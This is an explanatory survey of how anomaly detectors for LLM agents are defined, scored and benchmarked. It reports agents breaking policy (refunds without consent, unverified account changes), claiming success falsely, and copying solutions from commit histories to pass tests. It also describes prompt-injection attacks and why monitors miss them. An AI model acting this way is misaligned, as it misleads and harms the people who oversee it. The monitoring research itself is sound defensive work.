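# Comparing Anomaly Detectors for LLM Agents Without a Standard Benchmark

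## How agents are monitored and what a fair comparison requires

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through an external tool such as a database or payment service, and reads the result, until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and search the web. Because the model chooses each action as it goes, the same request can lead to different behaviour on different days, and an agent can go wrong without any program crashing. An anomaly detector, or monitor, tries to catch these failures automatically by reading the record of what an agent did and flagging whatever departs from what the operators expect of that agent on that task.

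Researchers have published many such monitors since 2025, but it is hard to tell which are better, partly because different teams mean different things by "anomaly."

### One run and its trace

The invented run below involves a support agent at an online shop and a customer whose kettle arrived broken. Its rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), which includes a simulated shop with an order database, tools that read and change it, and a written policy for the agent. The policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025), requires the agent to identify the customer first, to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and never to write to the customer and call a tool at the same time.

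| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is this? | Look up the customer by e-mail | Customer 4417 |
| 2 | Find the kettle | Fetch order 881 | Delivered; kettle, $48, paid by card |
| 3 | A refund needs consent | Ask whether to take the kettle back and return $48 to the card | The customer agrees |
| 4 | Go ahead | Call the refund tool | Refund accepted |
| 5 | Close the case | Tell the customer the money is on its way | Conversation ends |

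A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from request to end. Each row is a step, made up of a thought, an action and the resulting observation. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step the same way. A trace is the stored record of a run. Tracing software divides it into smaller units called spans, each a timed entry for one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such records, define a span for each model call. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, has its customers tag every span with a conversation identifier, the agent's name and the type of operation. The refund run would produce about nine spans: five for model calls, three for tool calls and one for the run as a whole.

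The record can contain much less. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents a step as a tool name, its arguments and the tool's output. This format omits steps 3 and 5, which call no tool, so a monitor could not tell a refund that the customer agreed to from one that nobody asked about.

In *A Survey on AgentOps*, a review of how to operate agents as engineers operate servers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider the trace the most important data an agent produces. In an ordinary web service, fixed rules or a user's clicks determine what one component sends to another. In an agent, the model writes those messages, so the trace should include the inputs and outputs of every step. Wang and colleagues would also like it to include the state of the agent's memory and plan before each decision. They write that agents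 currently have too few logs, traces and metrics compared with ordinary services, though they give no figures. They also warn of more data than operators can easily store. These complaints can both be true if the data lacks variety. Of the 17 monitoring tools they compare, only Langfuse has metrics for how well an agent retrieves documents.

### Five meanings of "anomaly"

Small changes to the refund run produce five different events, and someone in research or industry would call each of them an anomaly.

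| Meaning | What changes in the run | Order database at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | The agent refunds a toaster from the same order | Wrong |
| Bad step in a successful run | The agent fetches the same order three times before going on | Right |
| Tool or network fault | The refund tool times out and the agent tries again | Usually right |
| Policy violation | The agent skips step 3 and refunds without asking | Right |
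| Attack | A note that an outsider planted in the order record tells the agent to send the money to a gift card, and it does | Wrong |

τ-bench grades a run by how it ends. As *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing the judges of agents, describes the procedure, it compares the final database with a known goal state and checks whether the agent told the customer what it had to. A monitor that worked this way would catch the toaster and the gift card and pass the other three.

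This misses many violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which tests a tool for checking traces against an agent's written instructions, reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ², the successor to τ-bench. Some violations are minor. In 128 of 140 traces from Claude, for example, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which need not change the outcome. Others cost money. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline-support runs by GPT-5 that earned full marks but that an LLM judge had flagged. The review confirmed 30 of the flags, and the largest group, 13 cases, consisted of compensation or other actions that the policy did not allow.

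Alerts on errors and response times, long used by web services, would catch the timeout and probably nothing else in the table. Wang and colleagues print a log in which a weather tool times out and the agent falls back on cached data, and a run like that may end well. A run with a timeout may also end badly without the alert showing it, for example if the first refund went through before the timeout and the second attempt pays the customer twice.

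The gift card is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads through a tool. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses an LLM to compare each new action with the original request and earlier actions, and to judge whether the agent has begun to serve some other purpose. This check suits the gift card case well but suits the refund without consent badly, because the customer did want a refund and the agent's action serves that goal. The term "attack" also doesn't cover everything an attacker might do. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 security papers and found that 66% concerned prompt injection and other manipulation of the agent's inputs, while 4.7% concerned the misuse of tools and similar faults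 in its actions.

The five meanings also overlap. A run in which an agent puts money on a gift card counts as an attack, a policy breach and a failed task, so three teams could label it three different ways.

Formal definitions do not settle what counts as an anomaly. Wang and colleagues start from a definition in Who&When, a study of failures in multi-agent systems. In this definition, σ is a run, f(σ) is its result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and g(σ, i) is the same run with step i corrected. Step i is anomalous if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1, meaning that the run failed but would have succeeded with that one step corrected. A successful run therefore contains no anomalies. Wang and colleagues object that success does not rule out anomalies, and instead define an anomaly as any occurrence before, during or after execution that leads to "task interruption or failure to complete effectively".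 What this covers depends on how "effectively" is read. On a strict reading, the refund without consent did complete effectively, so this definition excludes it too.

Their survey divides anomalies into those within one agent and those between agents or in the system as a whole. The first group concerns the agent's reasoning, planning, actions, memory or computing environment. The second concerns task specification, security, communication, trust, termination (endless loops or stopping too soon) and emergent behaviour, which is trouble that arises from agents' interactions and that no single agent causes. Liu and colleagues define anomalies differently. They call a run inefficient whenever a shorter one would have reached the same outcome, so the three fetches of order 881 count as an anomaly even though they had no consequences.

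### The choices behind a monitoring task

Even with an agreed definition, two monitors may do different jobs, for example by judging different units. Liu and colleagues ask for a verdict on the run and the number of the first bad step; identifying that step is called localization. Abbasi and colleagues ask for a single score per finished run. Some problems appear only across many runs, such as a customer who reports a broken kettle every week or an agent whose refunds gradually increase after a model update.

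Timing matters as much. A monitor that checks the action at step 4, before money moves, has only three steps of evidence but can stop the action, whereas one that reads the finished trace has the outcome as evidence but can only report the problem. TrajAD, a detector by Liu and colleagues, checks the run at fixed intervals, and when it flags a step, the agent returns to the state before that step and tries again. Abbasi and colleagues study audits done after the run, so a hijack counted as "detected" in their results has already happened. Monitoring can even begin before the first step, since Wang and colleagues include unclear instructions among the anomalies in their survey, though they know of few effective methods for detecting them.

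Monitors also differ in what they are allowed to read. For reasoning errors, Wang and colleagues distinguish white-box methods, which use the model's internal parameters, from grey-box methods, which use only its output probabilities, and black-box methods, which use only the text. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) gives the example of MindGuard, which finds poisoned tools using the model's attention weights, which govern how much each part of the text influences the next word. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot see those weights, so it cannot use such a method even if it works well. Some black-box monitors read only tool names, the number of arguments and the length of each output, while others read the output itself, including anything an attacker wrote there.

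The last choice is the supervision level, or which labels the detector trains on: none, normal cases only, a few anomalies, or many. A team that launched its agent last week has traces but no labels. TrajAD was trained on a dataset of more than 60,000 runs, half of them anomalous. Comparing it with an untrained monitor would partly measure the benefit of having labels.

Detectors fall into five rough families:

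- Rules compare a trace with written conditions, such as "no refund before an explicit yes", and flag any breach.
- Statistical outlier detectors turn each run into numbers, such as its length or token count, and flag runs that lie far from the rest.
- Graph models represent steps, tools or agents as nodes and their interactions as links, and look for unusual structure.
- Trained sequence models learn from past traces how steps normally follow one another, or how good and bad runs differ, and score new runs accordingly.
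- LLM judges read the trace as text and answer a question about it.

Many systems combine these approaches. Agent-Sentry, one of the detectors in the audit by Abbasi and colleagues, runs an LLM judge after a trained classifier or rules and a list of permitted actions.

### How to score a monitor

Suppose the shop reviews 1,000 runs and finds that 100 were anomalous. Its monitor had flagged 125 runs, as follows.

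| | Anomalous | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives (TP) | 45 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

Four common scores come straight from this table:

- Precision, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 0.64
- Recall, the share of anomalies that the monitor flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80
- False-positive rate, the share of normal runs that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 0.05
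- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

More than a third of the alerts in this example are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, because precision also depends on prevalence, the share of runs that are anomalous.

All four scores assume that the monitor has already made up its mind. Most monitors actually produce a number for each run, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a run counts as flagged. ROC-AUC avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half:

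ROC-AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of the anomalous run and s⁻ that of the normal run. If two anomalous runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal runs score 0.6 and 0.1, the anomalous run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC gets its name because it is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It measures how well the monitor ranks runs, but not whether a usable threshold exists. None of the five scores measures localization when computed on whole runs. Localization needs a separate measure, such as how often the monitor names the exact step where the error began.

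### What would make a benchmark standard

Published results cannot be used to rank the detectors because they rely on different measures and test sets. The audit by Abbasi and colleagues covers eleven evaluations, the earliest from May 2025. TraceAegis, a rule-based detector, reports precision, recall, F1 and accuracy on a test set that is about half attacks. Praetor, which describes permitted behaviour as an automaton (a map of allowed states and moves), reports the attack success rate, the share of harmless tasks that fail and the delay it adds. SentinelAgent reports only qualitative results. Only four of the eleven works report a measure that does not depend on a threshold. In test sets that contain both normal and abnormal cases, the share of attacks or anomalies ranges from 16% to 86%.

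A standard benchmark would have to test every detector on the same runs, with the same division into training and test sets. It would also need a single definition of an anomaly, since a benchmark that counts three needless fetches as an anomaly may well rank the same monitors differently from one that ignores them. The scoring rules must stay fixed too. Besides the metric, they must specify the unit being scored, how thresholds are chosen, what a monitor may read and how many labels it may train on.

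Finally, people who didn't build the benchmark have to use it. Its builders pick the data, the baselines and often the winning method, and flaws tend to emerge when someone else tries something new on the same runs. For example, AgentDrift and AgentDojo are two collections of agent runs with and without attacks. Abbasi and colleagues, who built neither, found that surface wording alone is almost enough to separate the hijacked runs from the normal ones in both.

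Several candidates for a standard benchmark appeared in 2026. *OpenClawBench* (2026) classifies runs as normal or as one of five kinds of anomaly, and scores detectors by precision, recall and F1 on 2,646 test runs. AgentChaosBench and CatchBench came out the same year, as did *MAADBench* (2026), which covers systems of several agents. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, who wrote *MAADBench*, knew of no earlier benchmark for systematic anomaly detection in such systems. Shared data now exist in several competing versions, but it is unclear whether any of these benchmarks meets all four conditions, and none has been available long enough to establish outside use.

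## What task and attack benchmarks record about abnormal behaviour

Benchmarks for monitors are new, but researchers have used benchmarks for the agents themselves for years, and detector studies already reuse traces from two of them, SWE-Gym and τ-bench. However, these agent benchmarks contain only the labels needed to test whether an agent can finish a task or resist an attack.

### How task benchmarks grade a run

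τ-bench multiplies its two checks, on the final database and on what the agent told the customer, to give each run a reward r:

r = r_action × r_output

Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a run has to pass both.

In one *τ-bench* retail task, a simulated customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she must choose. She prefers the option that saves her the most money, but wants to know how much each would save. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and mention both "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages.

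An agent that does all this scores 1 even if it never asks for consent first, as in the kettle refund. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. An agent scores 0 if it exchanges the furniture, or if it returns the bottle but never mentions $41.64. Both failures get the same label, which doesn't show where either run went wrong.

An evaluator can learn a little more from the list of correct database changes that comes with each task. The exchange isn't on the list for Mei's task, so the evaluator can mark that step as wrong. But the agent may have gone wrong earlier, by misreading the policy or subtracting two prices incorrectly, and the list doesn't cover those steps.

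The second version of *τ-bench*, τ², has separate checks for the database, the information given to the customer, the required actions and other conditions written in plain language. An evaluator can therefore see which requirement failed, but not at which step. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released the current version, τ³-bench, on 18 March 2026. It adds voice conversations and a banking domain. It also corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks, so labels from earlier versions may be wrong. Harbor's packaged edition, *tau3-bench*, has 375 tasks in four domains.

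In Sierra's tests for the third version of *τ-bench*, the best model succeeded on about 25% of the banking tasks. A test set made from those runs would contain about three failures for every success, so a monitor would look more precise there than at a company whose agent usually succeeds.

WebArena and OSWorld also grade the end of a run. Agents use simulated websites in WebArena and a desktop computer in OSWorld, and a program for each task checks the final answer or the state the agent left behind. OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version from 2025, replaces the original OSWorld.

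The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) comes closer to labelling individual steps. Its simplest tests compare an agent's tool call with the calls the benchmark's builders accept as correct. Later versions add longer conversations and check the state of a simulated system after each turn. These checks can expose a wrong tool or argument, but a call that passes them can still break a company's policy.

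### Passing runs are not always normal

Many runs that pass a benchmark are poor examples of normal behaviour, even though they are the obvious choice when an evaluator needs normal runs to measure a monitor's false-positive rate. In *Beyond Task Completion*, GPT-5 checked τ-bench runs by three agents for six kinds of fault, such as breaking the policy, misreporting data or claiming an action that the agent never took. GPT-5 found at least one fault in 27% to 78% of the successful runs, depending on the agent and domain.

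If an evaluator treated every passing run as normal, a monitor that caught all of these faults and made no mistakes would appear to have a false-positive rate of 27% to 78%.

The exact range is uncertain. Human reviewers confirmed nearly all the flags they checked, but the study does not measure how many faults the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and a small misstatement counted as much as a forbidden refund. Even so, a quarter of the lowest figure would exceed the 5% false-positive rate of the shop's monitor in the earlier example.

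The opposite mismatch appears when an evaluator uses failed runs to test a monitor of procedure. The checker in *Willful Disobedience* scored how well τ² runs followed the rules on messages, and failed runs averaged 56.9 out of 100, compared with 70.2 for successful runs. As a detector of task failure, it had a ROC-AUC of only 0.68 and caught 48% of the failures at a threshold of 65. Yet when people reviewed 13 of its flags, they found no false alarms. The sample is small, but the checker may well be good at finding broken rules and still be poor at predicting failure. Some database errors also leave no sign in the conversation.

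*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of misleading run. A "corrupt success" passes although the agent broke the procedure, and a "false success" fails although the agent claims to have done the job. False successes are easier to label because the benchmark already records the failure, so the evaluator only needs to check what the agent claimed. For corrupt successes, a person or program has to check whether the agent followed the procedure.

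Some newer benchmarks check how an agent carries out a task. CXBench (2026), which covers customer service in regulated industries, scores procedure separately from outcome. SOPBench uses programs to check whether each action was permissible and whether the agent completed the procedure. OpenClawBench also counts anomalies in successful runs.

### What passing tests can hide

SWE-bench uses software tests instead of a target database. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent must edit the code to fix it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent's patch must pass two sets of tests. The first set, which failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards, shows whether the patch solves the problem. The second set, which passed both before and after the fix, shows whether the patch has broken anything else.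 SWE-Gym applies the same kind of check to tasks for training agents.

These tests grade the finished patch and can wrongly reject or accept it. When an overly strict test rejects a correct patch, a monitor that correctly raised no alarm appears to have missed a failure. When a test covers too little and accepts an incomplete patch, the monitor's correct alarm appears to be false.

Faulty tests and exposure to tasks in training have affected successive versions of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, replaced the original after developers found that 61.1% of the samples they reviewed had tests that might reject valid solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro because models had increasingly seen the Verified tasks in training. OpenAI then audited Pro and withdrew that recommendation.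 Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. The problem human reviewers reported most often was inadequate test coverage, which they found in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's automated review found it in 4.1%.

An agent can also pass a benchmark's tests by copying an existing solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories. The tests would mark those runs as successes.

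Security flaws can survive good functional tests as well, because a vulnerable program may do everything its users expect. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, all with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone. They obtained 1,030 valid traces and put each patch through four checks:

1. Does the code parse?
2. Does it pass the available functional checks, including any tests?
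3. Does Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, report a serious flaw?
4. Does the code combine untrusted input with dangerous operations in a way that suggests someone could exploit it?

The researchers looked for patches that passed the first two checks but failed at least one of the others. They found 252 and, after manual review, confirmed 170 of them as silent failures. Of those 170, 39 had a partial defence. In one case, an agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

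In 82 of the 170 cases the agent omitted a necessary protection, in 52 it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it added a defence that was incomplete or easy to bypass. The researchers rated 22 cases as critical.

These results show that passing runs can contain serious flaws, but they don't give a general rate. The team chose tasks to reveal more kinds of failure, used one fairly old model and tested only Python. The automated screen had a precision of 67% (170 / 252), but its recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the patches it had not flagged.

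Several frameworks included a reviewer agent, which is close to a built-in monitor. Bai and colleagues report that these reviewers rarely caught the confirmed flaws. But the sample contains only flaws that reached the final patch, so it leaves out any that a reviewer caught and removed earlier. The study therefore can't provide a detection rate for the reviewers.

On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. A detector trained on these data could therefore score well by recognizing the task, so all runs of the same task should go into either the training set or the test set.

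### What attack benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench measure how often an attacker can redirect an agent. AgentDojo uses indirect prompt injection in simulated applications, such as e-mail and banking, and checks whether the agent does what the attacker wants. It also measures whether the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack. InjecAgent gives the agent a tool result that already contains an attack and checks whether the agent carries it out. Agent Security Bench covers a wider range of attacks, including some on the agent's memory.

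In AgentHarm, the malicious party is the user. The benchmark scores whether the agent refuses a harmful request and, if it complies, how much of the task it completes. An agent that complies may be doing exactly what the user asked, so a monitor that only compares actions with the request would not flag it.

Of the five benchmarks, R-Judge comes closest to testing monitors. It has a model read the record of an agent's interaction and classify the behaviour as safe or unsafe, then compares the answer with a human label.

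The main result from an injection benchmark is usually an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants. This is a property of the agent, whereas a monitor's detection rate is its recall on hijacked runs. If a monitor with recall R stops every hijacked run that it flags before any harm occurs, then:

attack success rate with monitor = attack success rate without monitor × (1 − R)

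The attack success rate with a monitor running isn't enough to compare monitors, because it also depends on how often the agent falls for attacks. If an agent falls for 40% of attacks, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 lowers the rate to 4%. A monitor with a recall of 0.2 gives the same 4% when the agent falls for only 5% of attacks, even though it misses four-fifths of the hijacked runs and the first monitor misses a tenth. A monitor that reads only finished traces leaves the attack success rate unchanged, however many hijacked runs it detects.

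The evaluator must also decide what counts as a correct flag. If an agent resists 180 of 200 attacks, it is hijacked in 20 runs and reads the hostile text but continues its work in the other 180. A security team may want an alert for all 200 attempts. An operator who wants to halt only hijacked agents would count 180 of those alerts as false. Neither choice measures how the monitor treats ordinary runs without attacks, and neither does the attack success rate, which would fall to zero if the monitor blocked everything.

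Injection benchmarks have an advantage over task benchmarks because their builders know where the hostile text enters the run. But the builders also choose its wording and goal in advance, so a monitor may just learn the wording. Abbasi and colleagues found this weakness in AgentDojo. Attacks absent from the training data would be a harder test, but they would still only measure how well the monitor detects attacks.

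Unexpected behaviour often involves no attacker. *Willful Disobedience* reports seven instances in which o4-mini made account changes without verifying the customer's identity. In ten of the cases that Bai and colleagues confirmed, agents wrote secrets such as passwords or signing keys directly into the code. A monitor that recognizes every attack in InjecAgent could still miss all of these cases, because they contain no hostile instruction.

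### Benchmarks for agents that do monitoring work

SentinelBench, o11y-bench and AIOpsLab test agents whose job is to watch other things, rather than tools that monitor agents. In SentinelBench, the agent watches a simulated website and acts when something happens, for example by liking a song with the word "subway" in its lyrics when one appears. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) describes 100 such tasks on ten simulated sites. A database query at the end determines whether the agent succeeded.

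In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent must keep waiting until time runs out. These tasks resemble the normal cases needed to measure a false-positive rate. With a basic tool for pausing, GPT-5.4 passed only 70% of them, while every other combination of model and waiting tool passed at least 95%. Maldaner and colleagues read the logs of these failures and found GPT-5.4 giving up early and reporting that it had *not* found the event, so the failures were not simple false alarms.

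o11y-bench tests agents on observability, the work of understanding a computer system from its measurements, logs and traces. Grafana's *Introducing o11y-bench* (2026) describes 63 tasks, one of which asks which service built up the most retries over about six hours. The grader runs its own query on the same data and compares the result with the agent's answer. AIOpsLab tests whether agents can find and repair faults in cloud services. In both, the evidence comes from the computer system under investigation, and no score measures whether the agent could spot another agent's mistakes.

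The table below assumes that an evaluator runs agents on these benchmarks where necessary and gives the resulting traces to a monitor.

| Benchmark | What is labelled | Unit | Normal runs included? | Can a false-positive rate be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (current version: τ³) | Final database and required information | Run | Successful runs, some with bad procedure | Only for detecting task failure |
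| SWE-bench versions and SWE-Gym | Whether the patch passes tests | Run | Passing runs, some with hidden flaws | Only for detecting test failure |
| WebArena and OSWorld | Final answer or state | Run | Successful runs, without a check of procedure | Only for detecting task failure |
| BFCL | Tool calls or resulting state | Call or turn | Correct calls and turns | Only for detecting wrong calls or states |
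| AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench | Attack success and completion of the user's task | Run | Yes, tasks without attacks | Yes, for attacks |
| InjecAgent | Whether the agent follows the attack | Test case | No runs without attacks | Only if resisted attacks count as normal |
| AgentHarm | Refusal and completion of harmful tasks | Run | Yes, harmless versions of the tasks | Yes, for harmful requests |
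| R-Judge | Safe or unsafe behaviour | Record of an interaction | Yes, safe records | Yes |
| SentinelBench, o11y-bench and AIOpsLab | The agent's success at monitoring or diagnosis | Run | Successful runs, without a check of procedure | Only for detecting task failure |

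## Detectors tested on their authors' own data

Existing benchmarks label few kinds of abnormal behaviour, so teams that build a monitor often build its test data too. The five studies below, from 2025 and 2026, obtained their anomalies by applying rules to traces, inserting errors into good plans, staging attacks, or injecting faults while an agent was working. The method affects how hard the anomalies are to find, and therefore how well a detector scores.

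### Anomalies defined by rules

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, looked for failures that produce no clear error message. The team, mostly from IBM Research, ran two systems of cooperating agents, a stock market assistant and a research and writing assistant. They ran 525 requests through the stock assistant, using three versions of the assistant's standing instructions and three LLMs for each request. The paper reports 4,275 stock runs, but two digits were probably swapped, because 525 × 3 × 3 is 4,725 and the paper's counts of normal and anomalous runs also add up to 4,725. The writing assistant produced 894 runs.

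A script labelled a run as anomalous if it met any of three conditions:

- Drift: the run took a different path through the agents and tools from the one an expert expected for that request.
- Cycle: the run called any agent or tool more than once.
- Error: the trace recorded an error.

Under these rules, 62% of the stock runs and 64% of the writing runs were anomalous. The cycle rule is strict, since comparing two share prices may take two calls to the same tool. The error rule also includes failures that aren't silent. Of the 2,921 anomalous stock runs, 1,245 contained a recorded error, which an ordinary alert could catch. The team lists leaving out something the user had asked for as a silent failure, but a run with such an omission counted as anomalous only if it also broke one of the three rules.

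The detectors used 16 features of each run, including its duration and its number of steps and tokens. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, learned from labelled normal and anomalous runs. SVDD (support vector data description) learned a boundary around normal runs only, then flagged any run outside it. XGBoost was 98% accurate on the stock runs and 95% on the writing runs, and SVDD was 96% and 90% accurate. K-means, a clustering method that uses no labels, was 85% and 83% accurate.

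Accuracy is the share of all runs that a detector classifies correctly:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all runs

The scores imply a stock test set of 709 runs, 438 anomalous and 271 normal. A detector that never flagged anything would be right only on the normal runs, so its accuracy would be 271 / 709 = 38%. One that flagged every run would score 62%. XGBoost's 98% is far above both, but a detector that never flagged anything would also score 98% at a company where only 2% of runs were anomalous.

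Accuracy also obscures how much XGBoost and SVDD differ in false alarms. Their accuracies differ by less than two percentage points, but their precision and recall imply that XGBoost raised one false alarm on the stock test set and SVDD raised nine. Those counts give false-positive rates of 0.4% and 3.3%.

Some of this success probably comes from the labelling rules. Two of the most influential features were the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. The total is higher whenever a run repeats a step, so a detector can nearly reconstruct the cycle rule from these two features without learning whether the repetition did any harm. The anomalies that XGBoost missed were mostly short runs that took a wrong path without a cycle or an error, which are the failures that best fit the description "silent." SVDD also missed all 13 of these anomalies.

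Pathak and colleagues argue that both detectors' accuracy was higher than the agreement between human annotators, so the remaining mistakes are probably ambiguous cases. However, they measured human agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and measured the detectors with plain accuracy. When XGBoost is also measured by kappa, it scores about 96% on the stock runs, slightly below the annotators' 97.6%, and about 89% on the writing runs, above their 80.6%.

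### Errors inserted into good plans

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) took good plans from two public collections and had GPT-5 add one to three wrong steps. One plan for a telecom customer is to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a business landline. The altered version also includes searching for new applications to download and checking for tower maintenance. The added steps make sense on their own but have nothing to do with the task.

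Trajectory Guard uses one network to turn the task into a list of numbers and another to do the same for the sequence of steps. Training on good plans brings each task close to its own plan and pushes it away from other plans. It also teaches the second network to reconstruct the steps in order. The training loss L, which the model tries to minimize, adds the two goals together:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

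The first term is large when a plan doesn't match its task, and the second when the model reconstructs the sequence badly. Using both terms gave an F1 of 0.92 on a validation set, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone.

On the main test set of 1,000 good plans and 836 altered ones, F1 was also 0.92. An LLM judge using Gemini Flash 1.5 did slightly better, at 0.95, but took about 600 milliseconds per plan, while Trajectory Guard took 32. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity because GPT-5 made the anomalies. The same procedure produced the anomalies in the test set and in the validation set, which was used to set the detector's threshold. Because adding steps makes a plan longer, a method that only counted steps might do better than chance, but Advani doesn't test one.

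The study also tests Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of failures, the security benchmark RAS-Eval and Who&When. It flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 from Who&When. Neither test included any normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Recall alone can't show whether Trajectory Guard recognized the failures or flagged the runs because their format differed from its training data.

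### Attacks staged in test applications

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven multi-agent applications on two platforms, CrewAI and LangGraph. The applications included a trip planner, a story generator and a team that analyses home inspections. In some runs the researchers attacked the agents through the user's request, a malicious website or a poisoned document database. They also built two applications to provoke hallucinations (made-up information) and biased answers, which are harder to produce on demand.

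LumiMAS uses autoencoders, networks that compress a record and then reconstruct it. After training on normal runs, they should reconstruct unusual runs badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. One autoencoder takes 35 measurements of each agent's work, such as duration and token use, another takes the text the agents produce, and a third combines the two. The team collected more than 2,000 normal runs per application and used test sets of 200 runs, half of them anomalous.

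On the five CrewAI applications, which covered seven kinds of attack or failure, the combined detector averaged an F1 of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 27%. F1 was 0.94 for the malicious website, which trapped agents in a long series of links, but only 0.54 for the poisoned database, which does not necessarily change how long a run takes. The labelling rules left out some borderline answers, which made the hallucination test easier.

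An LLM can review each flagged run in a second stage. In Solomon and colleagues' comparison on the seven CrewAI scenarios, this lowered the combined detector's average false-positive rate from 28% to 10%. Average recall also fell from 76% to 68%, though they describe the loss as slight.

Their results also show that detectors can rank differently on different platforms. When an attacker gave the trip planner false information, the combined detector beat a GPT-4o judge on the CrewAI version, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.80. On the LangGraph version of the same application, the judge scored 0.95 and the combined detector 0.70.

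In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) staged attacks on an e-mail assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system of agents. In one attack, an e-mail tells the assistant to forward a harmful link to someone else, and the assistant does so. SentinelAgent combines a graph model with LLM-based checks for suspicious behaviour at each node and link, then compares the whole path with a library of known attack paths.

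He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks, but they give no detection rate, false-positive rate or comparison with another detector. The missing false-positive rate matters because one of their warning signs is that the agent that sorts e-mail hands a message to the agent that writes replies. Ordinary automatic replies take the same route, so they would trigger false alerts if that sign alone were enough to trigger one.

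In another staged e-mail, the sender asks what the user is doing, and the assistant replies that he is having dinner with his wife. He et al. count this as a leak. But the assistant's instructions are to check the calendar and explain when the user is busy, so another team might label the run normal.

### Faults injected while the agent works

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, introduced faults during runs and recorded when each one began. The faults included loops, repeated tool errors, changes of goal and corrupted content. The study has 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, from three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey writes in one passage that all the runs used real tools and in another that only 770 did. The paper doesn't give the overall share of faulty runs, but in one Gemini dataset it was 65 of 125.

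The main monitor learns from normal runs to predict measurements of the next step, such as its wording, tool use and response time. It then adds up its prediction errors with a method called CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − κ)

Here S_t is the running total after step t, z_t is how surprising the step was compared with normal runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If κ were 0.5 and every step had a surprise of 1, the total would rise by 0.5 each time. Several slightly odd steps can therefore set off an alarm even if none would do so alone. The threshold is set using only normal runs, so that a chosen share of them, such as 5%, would cross it.

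This approach needs several steps after a fault to work well. Compared with a simpler method that measures how far a step lies from normal ones, its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points higher when at least nine steps followed. Detection also varied by type of fault. Across nine datasets, the approach detected 48% to 100% of loops, but at most 20% of wrong documents.

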